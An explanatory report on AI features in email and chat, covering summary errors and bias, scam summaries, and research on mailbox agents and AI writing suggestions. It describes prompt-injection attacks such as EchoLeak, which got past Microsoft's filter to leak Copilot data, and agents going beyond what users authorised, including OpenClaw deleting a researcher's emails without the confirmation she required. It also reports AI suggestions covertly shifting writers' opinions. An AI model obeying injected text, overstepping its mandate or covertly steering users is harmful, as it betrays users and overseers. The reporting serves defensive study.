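Apple tested the summaries before launch. Apple (2024) describes a language model with about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which is small enough to run on a phone. Apple added separate adapters for summarising emails, messages and notifications. Each adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained for one task, using examples that larger models had written.

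Human graders then scored 750 summaries of each kind on five qualities. A summary counted as "good" only if it did well on all five, and as "poor" if it did badly on any one. Six months before the BBC complained, Apple concluded that its adapted models did better than a comparable model, but acknowledged that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance". Scores from a pre-launch test can't show how often the finished product misleads people, especially if rare errors do the most harm.

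The claim that summaries have improved since then rests partly on personal impressions. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, Ryan Christoffel recalled seeing about one inaccurate summary a week in iOS 18 and none in the months since news summaries returned. He also found no reports of new controversies. This is mildly encouraging, but he could have noticed an error only if the summary looked odd or he happened to compare it with the original.

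Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) provide the nearest thing to an independent error rate in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*. They gave Apple's on-device model 310 harmless texts to summarise, including emails, news and technical questions. The model refused 57 of them (18.4%), and Apple's more permissive setting made no difference. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, rated 86.2% of the summaries as supported by the original text.

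The margin of error suggests that the 86.2% covers only the 253 texts the model agreed to summarise. In that case, the share of all 310 texts that received a grounded summary was

0.816 × 0.862 ≈ 0.70

or about 70%. Three other small models refused nothing, but only 68–81% of their summaries were grounded. Apple's model was therefore the most faithful of the four when it did answer.

These figures are rough. A second AI judge disagreed with the first on 12% of cases, almost as many as the 14% of summaries that failed. No person checked the results, and the researchers didn't record which version of the operating system they used. They also had to use the general model that Apple offers to app developers, because Apple doesn't give outsiders access to its summary adapters. The error rate in the notifications people see could be higher or lower.

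Pandey and colleagues also tested whether users could spot the model's mistakes from the way it writes. They trained a program to tell right short factual answers from wrong ones using 15 visible features, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, the program would identify the right one about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. They didn't repeat the test with summaries, but "Netanyahu arrested" reads like any other headline, so mistakes in summaries are probably hard to spot this way too.

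*MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, suggests that a model small enough to run on a phone can be about as faithful to its source as a much larger one, so the size limit on phones may not explain the errors in summaries. When models answered from a supplied document, Google's Gemma 4, which is small enough for a phone, had an unfaithfulness rate of 2.6–3.6%, compared with 1.0–3.7% for a model about a hundred times larger and 6.3–6.7% for Gemma 3n, an older small model. The task was different from summarising notifications, but the result is a reason to test each company's summaries separately rather than apply Apple's figures to those from Google, Microsoft or Meta.

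Apple has since replaced the model. Its third generation of models, announced in June 2026, includes a new 3-billion-parameter model built with Google. *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that iOS 27 reached users in September with "the next generation of Apple Intelligence". Apple reports that graders preferred the new model's response on 45.6% of general text prompts and the old model's on 23.3%. It also published results for synthetic voices and dictation in the announcement, but none for notification summaries. The new model probably summarises better too, but the graders' preference for its general answers doesn't show how often its summaries are wrong.

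### What summaries add and leave out about people

Summaries can treat groups of people differently even when each one looks reasonable by itself. In February 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics published tests of Apple's on-device model for this problem. It wrote 200 fictional news stories and made four versions of each, with a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian main character. The model summarised every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*.

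The summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was White, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. A summary can be accurate whether or not it mentions ethnicity, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to complain. But someone who reads many will see ethnicity mentioned more often for some groups than for others, even if the original reports mention it equally. Differences between the stories can't explain the gap, because the four versions of each story were otherwise the same. The 8,000 summaries are weaker evidence than their number suggests, since they include ten repeats of each version and all come from the same 200 stories.

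The researchers also used 200 real BBC headlines and found that summaries kept women's first names 80% of the time and men's 69%. This comparison is weaker because the men and women in real headlines may differ in other ways, such as how many are politicians whom readers know by surname.

Other tests used deliberately ambiguous texts. In more than 70,000 work scenarios, a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs, such as a nurse and a surgeon, so a faithful summary would leave the reference ambiguous. Another 900 scenarios covered other social characteristics, including details unrelated to religion, such as pregnancy and height. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) also gives results for Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third the size of Apple's. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two before it.

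| Model and test | Summaries that made an unsupported link | Of those, links that fit a stereotype | Stereotyped links as a share of all summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, work scenarios | 77% | 67% | 52% |
| Apple, other social scenarios | 15% | 72% | 11% |
| Gemma3-1B, other social scenarios | 6% | 59% | 4% |

Random guesses between the two people would have fitted the stereotype about half the time. The actual rates were 67% and 72%, so stereotypes clearly influenced the guesses, but they don't explain why the model guessed at all. In one text, one of two clients had tested positive, and nothing indicated which. The summary gave the result to the gay client, but naming the other client would have been just as unfounded. The comparison with Gemma3-1B suggests that a small model can avoid many of these guesses.

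The figure of 70,000 comes from AI Forensics itself. The Decoder and AppleInsider say the whole study covered more than 10,000 summaries, which greatly understates its size if each scenario produced at least one summary. The study's main limitation, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, is that the researchers ran their texts through a custom app built with Apple's developer tools.

Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* describes these tools as giving access to "the same on-device model that powers Apple Intelligence". The study is therefore relevant to Apple's own features, but those also use adapters, which could weaken or strengthen the bias. The results apply more directly to other companies' apps that use the general model to summarise text. The study predates the model in iOS 27.

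The ambiguous texts are good for exposing a bias because they give the model no reason to choose either person. But real messages often make clear who "she" is, and nobody knows how many don't, so the 77% can't be taken as the share of real notifications that contain a wrong guess. Researchers could estimate that share better by sending matched messages to ordinary iPhones and recording the summaries on the screen.

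### When the summary makes a scam look genuine

Even a faithful summary can do harm, for example when a mail assistant summarises confidential messages against company policy or when the message is a scam. In August 2024, before the public launch, people testing Apple Intelligence found that the Mail app was marking phishing emails as priority. Phishing emails imitate a bank or another trusted organisation to obtain passwords or money. Android Authority suggested that the feature relied only on the emails' text. Scammers write their messages to sound urgent, so a system that prioritises urgent wording is likely to mark them as priority.

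Similar cases appeared after the launch. In Crikey's *Apple’s new AI feature rewords scam messages* (2025), an Australian user describes a scam email that their phone summarised and marked as a priority. The notification described a tax payment of 751.23 Australian dollars as "pending preparation for Lodgement". Other users posted screenshots of a summarised text that claimed to come from the US Postal Service and of a scam email whose summary presented it as a security matter.

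People often recognise scams by details that a summary leaves out. The usual clue is a misspelled or unfamiliar sender address, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence is marking phishing scams as priority emails*. Clumsy wording can also give a scam away, but the model replaces it with fluent text. Daswin De Silva, a professor of AI at La Trobe University in Melbourne, told Crikey that summaries make genuine and fraudulent messages look the same, so users have to open the originals to tell them apart.

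These reports are screenshots and individual accounts, mostly from the feature's first months. They don't show how often the feature promoted a scam, whether anyone lost money as a result, or how iOS 27 handles such messages. Crikey mentions that Australians reported losing $2.7 billion to scams in 2023, but Apple Intelligence didn't exist then.

More accurate summaries wouldn't solve this problem. The tax notification may have matched the scam email perfectly. If so, it would pass the groundedness test that Pandey and colleagues used. The software would need to check who sent a message before summarising it, and either leave suspicious messages unsummarised or add a warning.

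## What can go wrong when an assistant reads and acts on a whole mailbox?

An assistant connected to a whole mailbox can do more harm than a bad notification summary, which misleads one reader about a few messages. The assistant can search years of correspondence, and some assistants can also send and delete mail. It may read mail it shouldn't, follow instructions that its user didn't write, or carry out a legitimate request wrongly. These failures have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with the others.

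### Reading mail it should have left alone

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a business assistant that answers questions using a worker's email, documents and chats. A company can label messages as confidential and set a data-protection rule that stops Copilot from processing them. In January 2026, customers found that Copilot's chat was summarising labelled emails anyway. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and dated it to 21 January. In a 3 February advisory, it blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The fault doesn't seem to have affected other folders, though TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent reply may contain incoming emails from the same thread.

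The Stack reports that Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem, but the fix was still reaching some customers on 19 February. The fault got little attention until mid-February. Microsoft's first alert had described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which doesn't sound like a data-protection rule failing.

Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. It said the users had written the emails themselves. That makes the fault much less serious than a leak to strangers, but the rule is meant to keep text from the AI tool rather than from its author, and for weeks it failed to do so. Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within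 organisations. It also hadn't confirmed how many customers were affected, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*.

Ordinary software, not the language model, caused this failure. The software decides which emails the model receives, and it passed on emails that it should have withheld. A better model would not have prevented this. Office365ITPros argues that Microsoft could easily have caught the fault by testing the rule on the Sent Items folder before release. When the site ran such a test after the fix, using a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny", Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents.

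In other cases the model itself searches places it shouldn't. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. The agent searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file there.

### Obeying text the user didn't write

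An ordinary mail program displays the body of an email. A language model receives it in the same stream of text as its instructions and has to work out which parts to act on, which makes prompt injection possible.

Software can mark where an email begins and ends, but the markers are text too. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, uses such markers, according to its documentation. It also removes certain strings of characters from outside text, because some models would read them as the start of a new speaker's turn. Without that step, a sender could write an email that those models mistake for the operator's instructions.

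Researchers warned about prompt injection before most of these products existed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with distinguishing injections that a user types from those hidden in outside content. They cite Greshake and colleagues for the warning that instructions hidden in emails, documents or websites could make a system work for an attacker, causing financial loss or leaking personal data.

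Two years later, the security team Aim Labs showed that Copilot had this weakness. A single crafted email could make Copilot disclose data it had access to, without the user clicking on anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw, named EchoLeak, in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June, according to Willison (2025). Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack got past a filter Microsoft had built to detect injections. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but that there was no evidence of malicious use.

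Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition to measure how often prompt injections succeed. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 simulated situations. In one situation, the user asked for urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

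The participants had advantages that real attackers would normally lack. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. The researchers therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they happen. On the other hand, a low rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

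1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a real attacker may not learn which ones worked, but the calculation shows why Willison regards 99% protection as a failing grade in security.

Companies have since replaced the models in the competition, but newer ones remain vulnerable. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that agents went beyond what their users had authorised in 17.6% of runs that contained a planted malicious instruction. The rate was 11.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.9% for GLM 5.3, a Chinese model. These rates don't show that models have become easier to attack, because the competition counted every failed attempt by people of varying skill, and its attacks usually had to stay hidden as well.

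OpenAI calls prompt injection "an open challenge" and says it could lead an assistant to forward a sensitive email. Agents may also fall for ordinary fraud. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers a security report that found agents "as naive as people".

### Getting a legitimate request wrong

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her real inbox. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* reports that she had asked it to suggest which emails to delete or archive and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting emails without confirming. Commands from her phone didn't stop it, so she ran to the computer hosting it "like I was defusing a bomb". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*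 reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks.

Yue suspected that her real inbox was too large. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software compresses earlier material to make room, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains. The compression may have dropped her instruction to confirm. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed one.

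It isn't clear how much mail Summer Yue lost. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records an attempt to delete emails. No attacker was involved, and the request was harmless. Yue's instruction failed as a safeguard because it was only another line of text in the model's input. Software that blocked every deletion until she pressed a button would have worked whether or not the model remembered that instruction.

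This kind of overstepping is a common complaint in collections of similar cases. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), 261 of 695 cases involved an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which divides failures more finely, attributes 7.5% to agents expanding the task and 4.2% to agents taking consequential steps without asking, compared with 1.2% to agents asking unnecessarily. However, people may be more likely to report the first two kinds of failure. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) objected more to unauthorised actions than to incorrect output. Neither collection counts the tasks that went well, so neither gives an error rate.

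Benchmarks do give error rates, but only for simulated work. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks involving a calendar, an inbox of 500 emails and other records. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested eight models on 206 tasks centred on email. Zhang and colleagues developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases of agents overstepping, and ran each task with four models in three agent programs.

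| Test | What it counts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles and Miller | Tasks with a harmful side effect, such as an email to the wrong person | 1.9% (Claude Fable 5) | 44.3% (Mistral Small 4) |
| Singh and colleagues | Tasks that the model failed | 66.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 79.1% (GPT-5) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Runs with an action the user hadn't authorised | 10.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.6% (GLM 5.3) |

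The first row includes the clearest evidence of progress. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4, caused harmful side effects in 26% of tasks, though that was on an earlier version of the test, which contained more errors. Models still make some basic mistakes. When a user asked for a meeting with a colleague if the colleague had overdue tasks, one model booked it even though his unfinished tasks were due that day and not yet overdue.

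Even at a rate of 1.9%, someone who delegated ten tasks a day would get a harmful side effect about every five days. The rate could be higher in real inboxes, which contain spam and thousands of old messages. The test tasks have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

Singh and colleagues' results look far worse. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of tasks in Styles and Miller's test, but a version of it passed only 27.7% of Singh and colleagues' tasks. Some of these failures came from flaws in the test itself. It lacked the tools or accounts needed for 54 tasks, although excluding those tasks lowers the scores further. The simulated mailbox also didn't fully update after an agent changed something, so an agent that checked its own work could see the old version.

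In that test, 99.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's commands ran without an error, but the model passed only a third of the tasks. Deleting the wrong email is a valid command, so it doesn't produce an error.

Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs in Zhang and colleagues' test. Everyday requests should cause less trouble, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures and put some pressure to overstep into each. Their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised is therefore too strong. The comparisons between conditions are more informative. The rate was almost the same when the model reasoned at low effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures from the user's instructions or the surroundings (23.5%) than under malicious injections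 (17.6%), and a filter that caught every injection would not prevent the ordinary cases.

### What is known about Muse and Dots?

These risks now reach consumers through personal agents that work in the background. Meta launched one, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI introduced its own, Dots, three weeks later (Wright, 2026, *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*). Users can connect Muse to their email and other services. OpenAI says Dots can schedule meetings and arrange travel (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

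Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, published on launch day, Meta vice president Sheasha (2026) writes that letting it run unattended with their inboxes and calendars "didn’t always work out as planned". Meta designed the system on the assumption that attackers may get control of the agent. Each user's Muse runs in an isolated part of its own cloud computer and never receives the real passwords or keys to connected accounts. A separate program called Sentinel controls everything the agent does in the outside world. Meta also pays up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

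On 21 September, security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malicious software already running on a Mac could capture the code used to control Muse, and he used it to obtain the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the Mac app within a day, according to *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). Like the Copilot fault, the Muse flaw was an ordinary software error outside the model.

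*Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story, describes another flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's cloud computer. Fadilpašić (2026) writes in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that in November researchers reported a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose private chats.

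All three reports describe what an attacker could do, which isn't evidence that anyone did it. They also don't show how often Muse deletes or sends the wrong email. The launch coverage of Dots doesn't help either, since it mostly describes what OpenAI says Dots can do. The benchmarks tested models in the researchers' own setups, so their rates may not apply to Muse or Dots.

### What do the defences cost?

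The most dependable defence is to give the agent less access. Willison argues that data theft becomes possible when a system combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send information out. A mailbox agent has all three by default, because anyone can write to it and it can write to anyone. Removing one prevents the theft but also removes a useful feature. For example, an agent that can't send email can't leak data that way, but the user has to send every reply. OpenAI made this kind of trade-off in February 2026 when it introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits or disables features such as web browsing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*.

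A milder option is to show the agent only selected messages. In December 2026, OpenAI began giving Dots their own email addresses, so users can forward a message or copy a Dot into a conversation without connecting their inbox (Sharma, 2026, *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Dots their own email addresses*). A Dot used this way can't search or delete the rest of the mailbox. But it also can't find an important email that the user forgot to forward, and a forwarded email could still contain a prompt injection.

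Separating untrusted text from the user's instructions is less inconvenient for the user but gives weaker protection. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter, and Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers continue to defeat proposed defences. Complete separation would also make a mailbox assistant much less useful, because many legitimate emails contain requests. If a colleague writes "please send me the March invoice", the user may well want the agent to send it. The model has to judge which requests its user would approve, and attackers try to exploit that judgement. Meta's Sentinel reduces the damage when the model judges wrongly, but a program that checks outgoing actions may not detect that the user only wanted a draft.

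Asking the user before each important action should catch both injections and the agent's own mistakes, if the user notices them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action themselves, while a second group had a model review the actions for them. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

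The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than when each action required approval. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they often said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group.

The study's figures also imply that no design worked very well. The 35 members of the third group, who had four rules each, faced 245 unrequested actions in total and blocked about 40% of them. Adding the reported differences gives about 54% for review by a model and 60% for approving every action, so even people who saw every action apparently let about 40% of the unrequested ones through. However, the participants were supervising an invented day and might take more care with their own mail.

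Zhang and colleagues also found that agents overstepped less often when they consulted the user before finishing the task (14.0% of runs, against 21.6% of the rest). Part of the difference may come from the kinds of task that prompt an agent to ask. The simulated user also rejected every unauthorised proposal, whereas Yan's participants did not.

Developers can't easily check whether a model will ask the user at the right moments. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that how often a model chose to act could change by up to 52.5 percentage points when the same decision was presented in a different but equivalent way. A model that asks reliably in a test may therefore act without asking in a product.

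The same paper points out that moving a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is very different from deleting it permanently. A mail program could apply this distinction without relying on the model, by letting an agent move messages to the trash but never empty it. Yue could then have recovered her emails without having to answer extra confirmation prompts. An email sent to the wrong person is much harder to take back, so asking for confirmation is more useful before sending.

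## How do AI-written replies and suggestions change what people say to each other?

Most AI writing features in email and chat leave the user to press send, so they can't act on a misunderstanding as a mailbox agent can. Some offer a few short replies under a message, such as "Sounds good!". Autocompletion shows grey text ahead of the cursor, which the user accepts by pressing a key. Other features draft the whole message from a brief instruction. By 2024, Chrome and Edge offered autocompletion by default (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*).

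In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email replies on phones, replies were 77% longer when AI drafted the whole message than when people wrote without AI. People also send much of the AI's text without editing it. Participants in that study made no changes to 92% of the suggestions they accepted. In *Vernacular english literacy practices among language students using AI*, a Saudi case study, one employee describes having ChatGPT edit work emails: "I just copy, paste, and send them without reading them."

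Researchers have to compare groups of people who write with and without AI to find out whether suggestions make people more cheerful, more confident or more alike. Such a change would not be visible in a single message, and each message may be perfectly acceptable on its own.

### Do suggested replies make conversations friendlier?

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue in a messaging app. They randomly assigned who could use Google's suggested replies, which made up 14.3% of the messages sent. People with access to the suggestions sent 10.2% more messages per minute. People rated partners who used more suggestions as more cooperative and felt closer to them, without knowing which messages were suggestions.

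A second experiment, with 291 pairs, tested whether the tone of the suggestions affected the tone of the conversation. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's suggestions did (d = 0.32), so whoever supplies the suggestions can influence a conversation's tone. Google's suggestions didn't make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions.

These were short stock phrases, and language models can now tailor a suggestion to the people in the conversation. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) tested this with small groups that discussed controversial topics in four three-minute rounds. Participants could change groups after each round. Some received suggestions that firmly restated their own view, some received suggestions aimed at finding common ground, and some received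 none. AI wrote 45% of messages in the first condition and 37% in the second, and participants sent 96% of the suggestions they used without editing them.

The common-ground suggestions made people less likely to end up grouped with those who agreed with them. The researchers' measure of this sorting, which runs from −1 to 1, fell by 0.135. The firmer suggestions didn't change it significantly, although the groups' opinions moved further apart. Few participants changed their own opinion, so the difference came from whom they chose to talk to. In a later experiment, simply telling people to be cooperative had no detectable effect.

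A minority of users can set the tone in such a group. More than 70% of participants used AI for fewer than half of their messages, but those who relied on it more also sent more messages.

Other tools have had less welcome effects. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) had 680 Americans, in groups of five, discuss pets, the health benefits of oats and a political proposal on a mock social platform. All four AI tools they tested, including suggested replies, made comments longer and increased "dislike" reactions. None led participants to rate each other's comments as better or more informative. When participants were offered agreeing, neutral and disagreeing replies, they chose the agreeing ones 49% of the time and the disagreeing ones 21%. That may keep a discussion polite, but it could also hide how much people disagree.

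### What happens when people suspect a machine?

Participants in Hohenstein's study who thought their partner was using suggested replies rated that partner as less cooperative and more dominant, and felt less close to them. But they were poor at guessing who used suggested replies. Suspected and actual use had a correlation of only 0.22, so some people were probably judged harshly for messages they had written themselves.

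The experiment didn't assign suspicion at random, so someone who found a partner cold may have decided afterwards that a machine was involved. Actual use was assigned at random, which makes the evidence that it improved ratings stronger than the evidence that suspicion lowered them.

People are more likely to suspect others of using AI once they know that AI tools are available. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, participants without AI tools thought that 13.8% of the others were using AI, while those offered suggested replies thought that 43.6% were. Their suspicion had a basis, since 64% of that group used a suggestion at least once.

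Readers may trust writers who used AI more than those who didn't, if they don't know who used it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, gave 802 people 20 pence at a time and had them decide how much to entrust to the writer of a paragraph. The entrusted money would triple, and the writer could choose how much to return. People entrusted 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI, without knowing who had.

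The harm done by suspecting that AI wrote a message may depend on the message's purpose. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, concludes that people see less effort and sincerity in messages they believe AI helped to write, especially emotional ones. People seem to object mainly to the sender outsourcing the effort. Much of that evidence comes from imagined situations rather than real exchanges. Authorship seems to matter less for political arguments. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labeling policy messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels.

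### Does everyone start to sound the same?

Röttger's main study shows how full drafts change the impression a writer makes. In it, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each opinion from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or finished paragraph. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

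About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, AI made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 3.7 points less angry. It also made them seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. Confidence ratings rose 18.3 points for writers who had seemed unsure of themselves, but only 2.6 points for those who had already seemed confident. The changes were smaller but still present when the model started from a finished paragraph.

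Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme. Warning them that AI might make them seem so had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred the AI version. Instructing the model to preserve their position didn't help either. The researchers then had the software produce several drafts and pick the one least likely to exaggerate. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but writers preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. These drafts also sounded less clear and confident, which suggests that the clarity and confidence writers like in AI text are hard to separate from the exaggeration they dislike.

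AI also made readers much more likely to take the writer for a native English speaker. That could help someone who faces prejudice because of their English, but a tool that makes everyone sound like the same kind of native speaker can also erase differences that aren't mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and then to email their boss asking for leave. Some had autocompletion from GPT-4o and others did not. The Indians who had it wrote more like the Americans and described their own food and festivals as a Westerner might. It also sped up the Americans' writing more than the Indians'. Each of the four groups (Indians and Americans, with and without AI) had only 24 to 36 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

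Chatbot users can ask for a particular variety of English, which autocompletion usually doesn't allow, but they may not get it. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), linguists report that when asked for Nigerian English, ChatGPT produced text full of Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different language. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for British English but found that it often reverted to American English. These are individual trials, so they don't show how often such requests fail.

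Language models have a similar problem with African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models underused some of its features and rarely or never used many of them as native speakers do. The researchers suggest that training models to avoid "improper" language may be partly responsible.

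### Can a suggestion change the writer's mind?

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set up to favor one side. Participants who received suggestions were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for the favored side in any given sentence.

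Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the effect persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on the post, so laziness doesn't fully explain it. Their stated opinions also shifted. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, similar to the effect of one-sided AI search summaries. Even when the assistant's suggestions opposed their own view, only 30% of participants noticed that they were unbalanced.

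Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in March 2026 and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first experiment, suggestions favouring standardised tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the information alone can't account for the shift. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions, though they may differ from the rest in other ways.

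In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved toward its position, while those of people who wrote alone didn't. Warning people about the bias before or after the task made no difference.

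One possible explanation is that people infer their own beliefs from what they have just written. Another comes from *Reactive Writers* (2026), which found that people using an opinionated assistant spent less effort recalling their own ideas and more evaluating the assistant's.

The newer experiments make the original finding more convincing because they covered more topics and measured participants' earlier opinions. But some of the same researchers worked on both studies, both used deliberately biased assistants, and neither tested whether the change lasted. A commercial product with a milder, accidental bias might have a much smaller effect.

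### Does hidden persuasion work in everyday use?

Only experiments with set tasks and paid participants have found that AI suggestions make messages friendlier and pull writing toward Western styles, that autocompletion shifts opinions, and that people think less of those they suspect of using AI. The conversations lasted minutes and were usually between strangers. Friends who know each other's writing might react differently.

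Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a setting closer to everyday life, though they tested a chatbot and not a writing assistant. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used the researchers' chatbot for whatever they liked. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Other users had an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

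| Shift toward the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, although the shift on the full set of questions was barely statistically significant. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw basic income mentioned.

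Rarity explains only part of the weak result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the argument affected only people who saw it, the average effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

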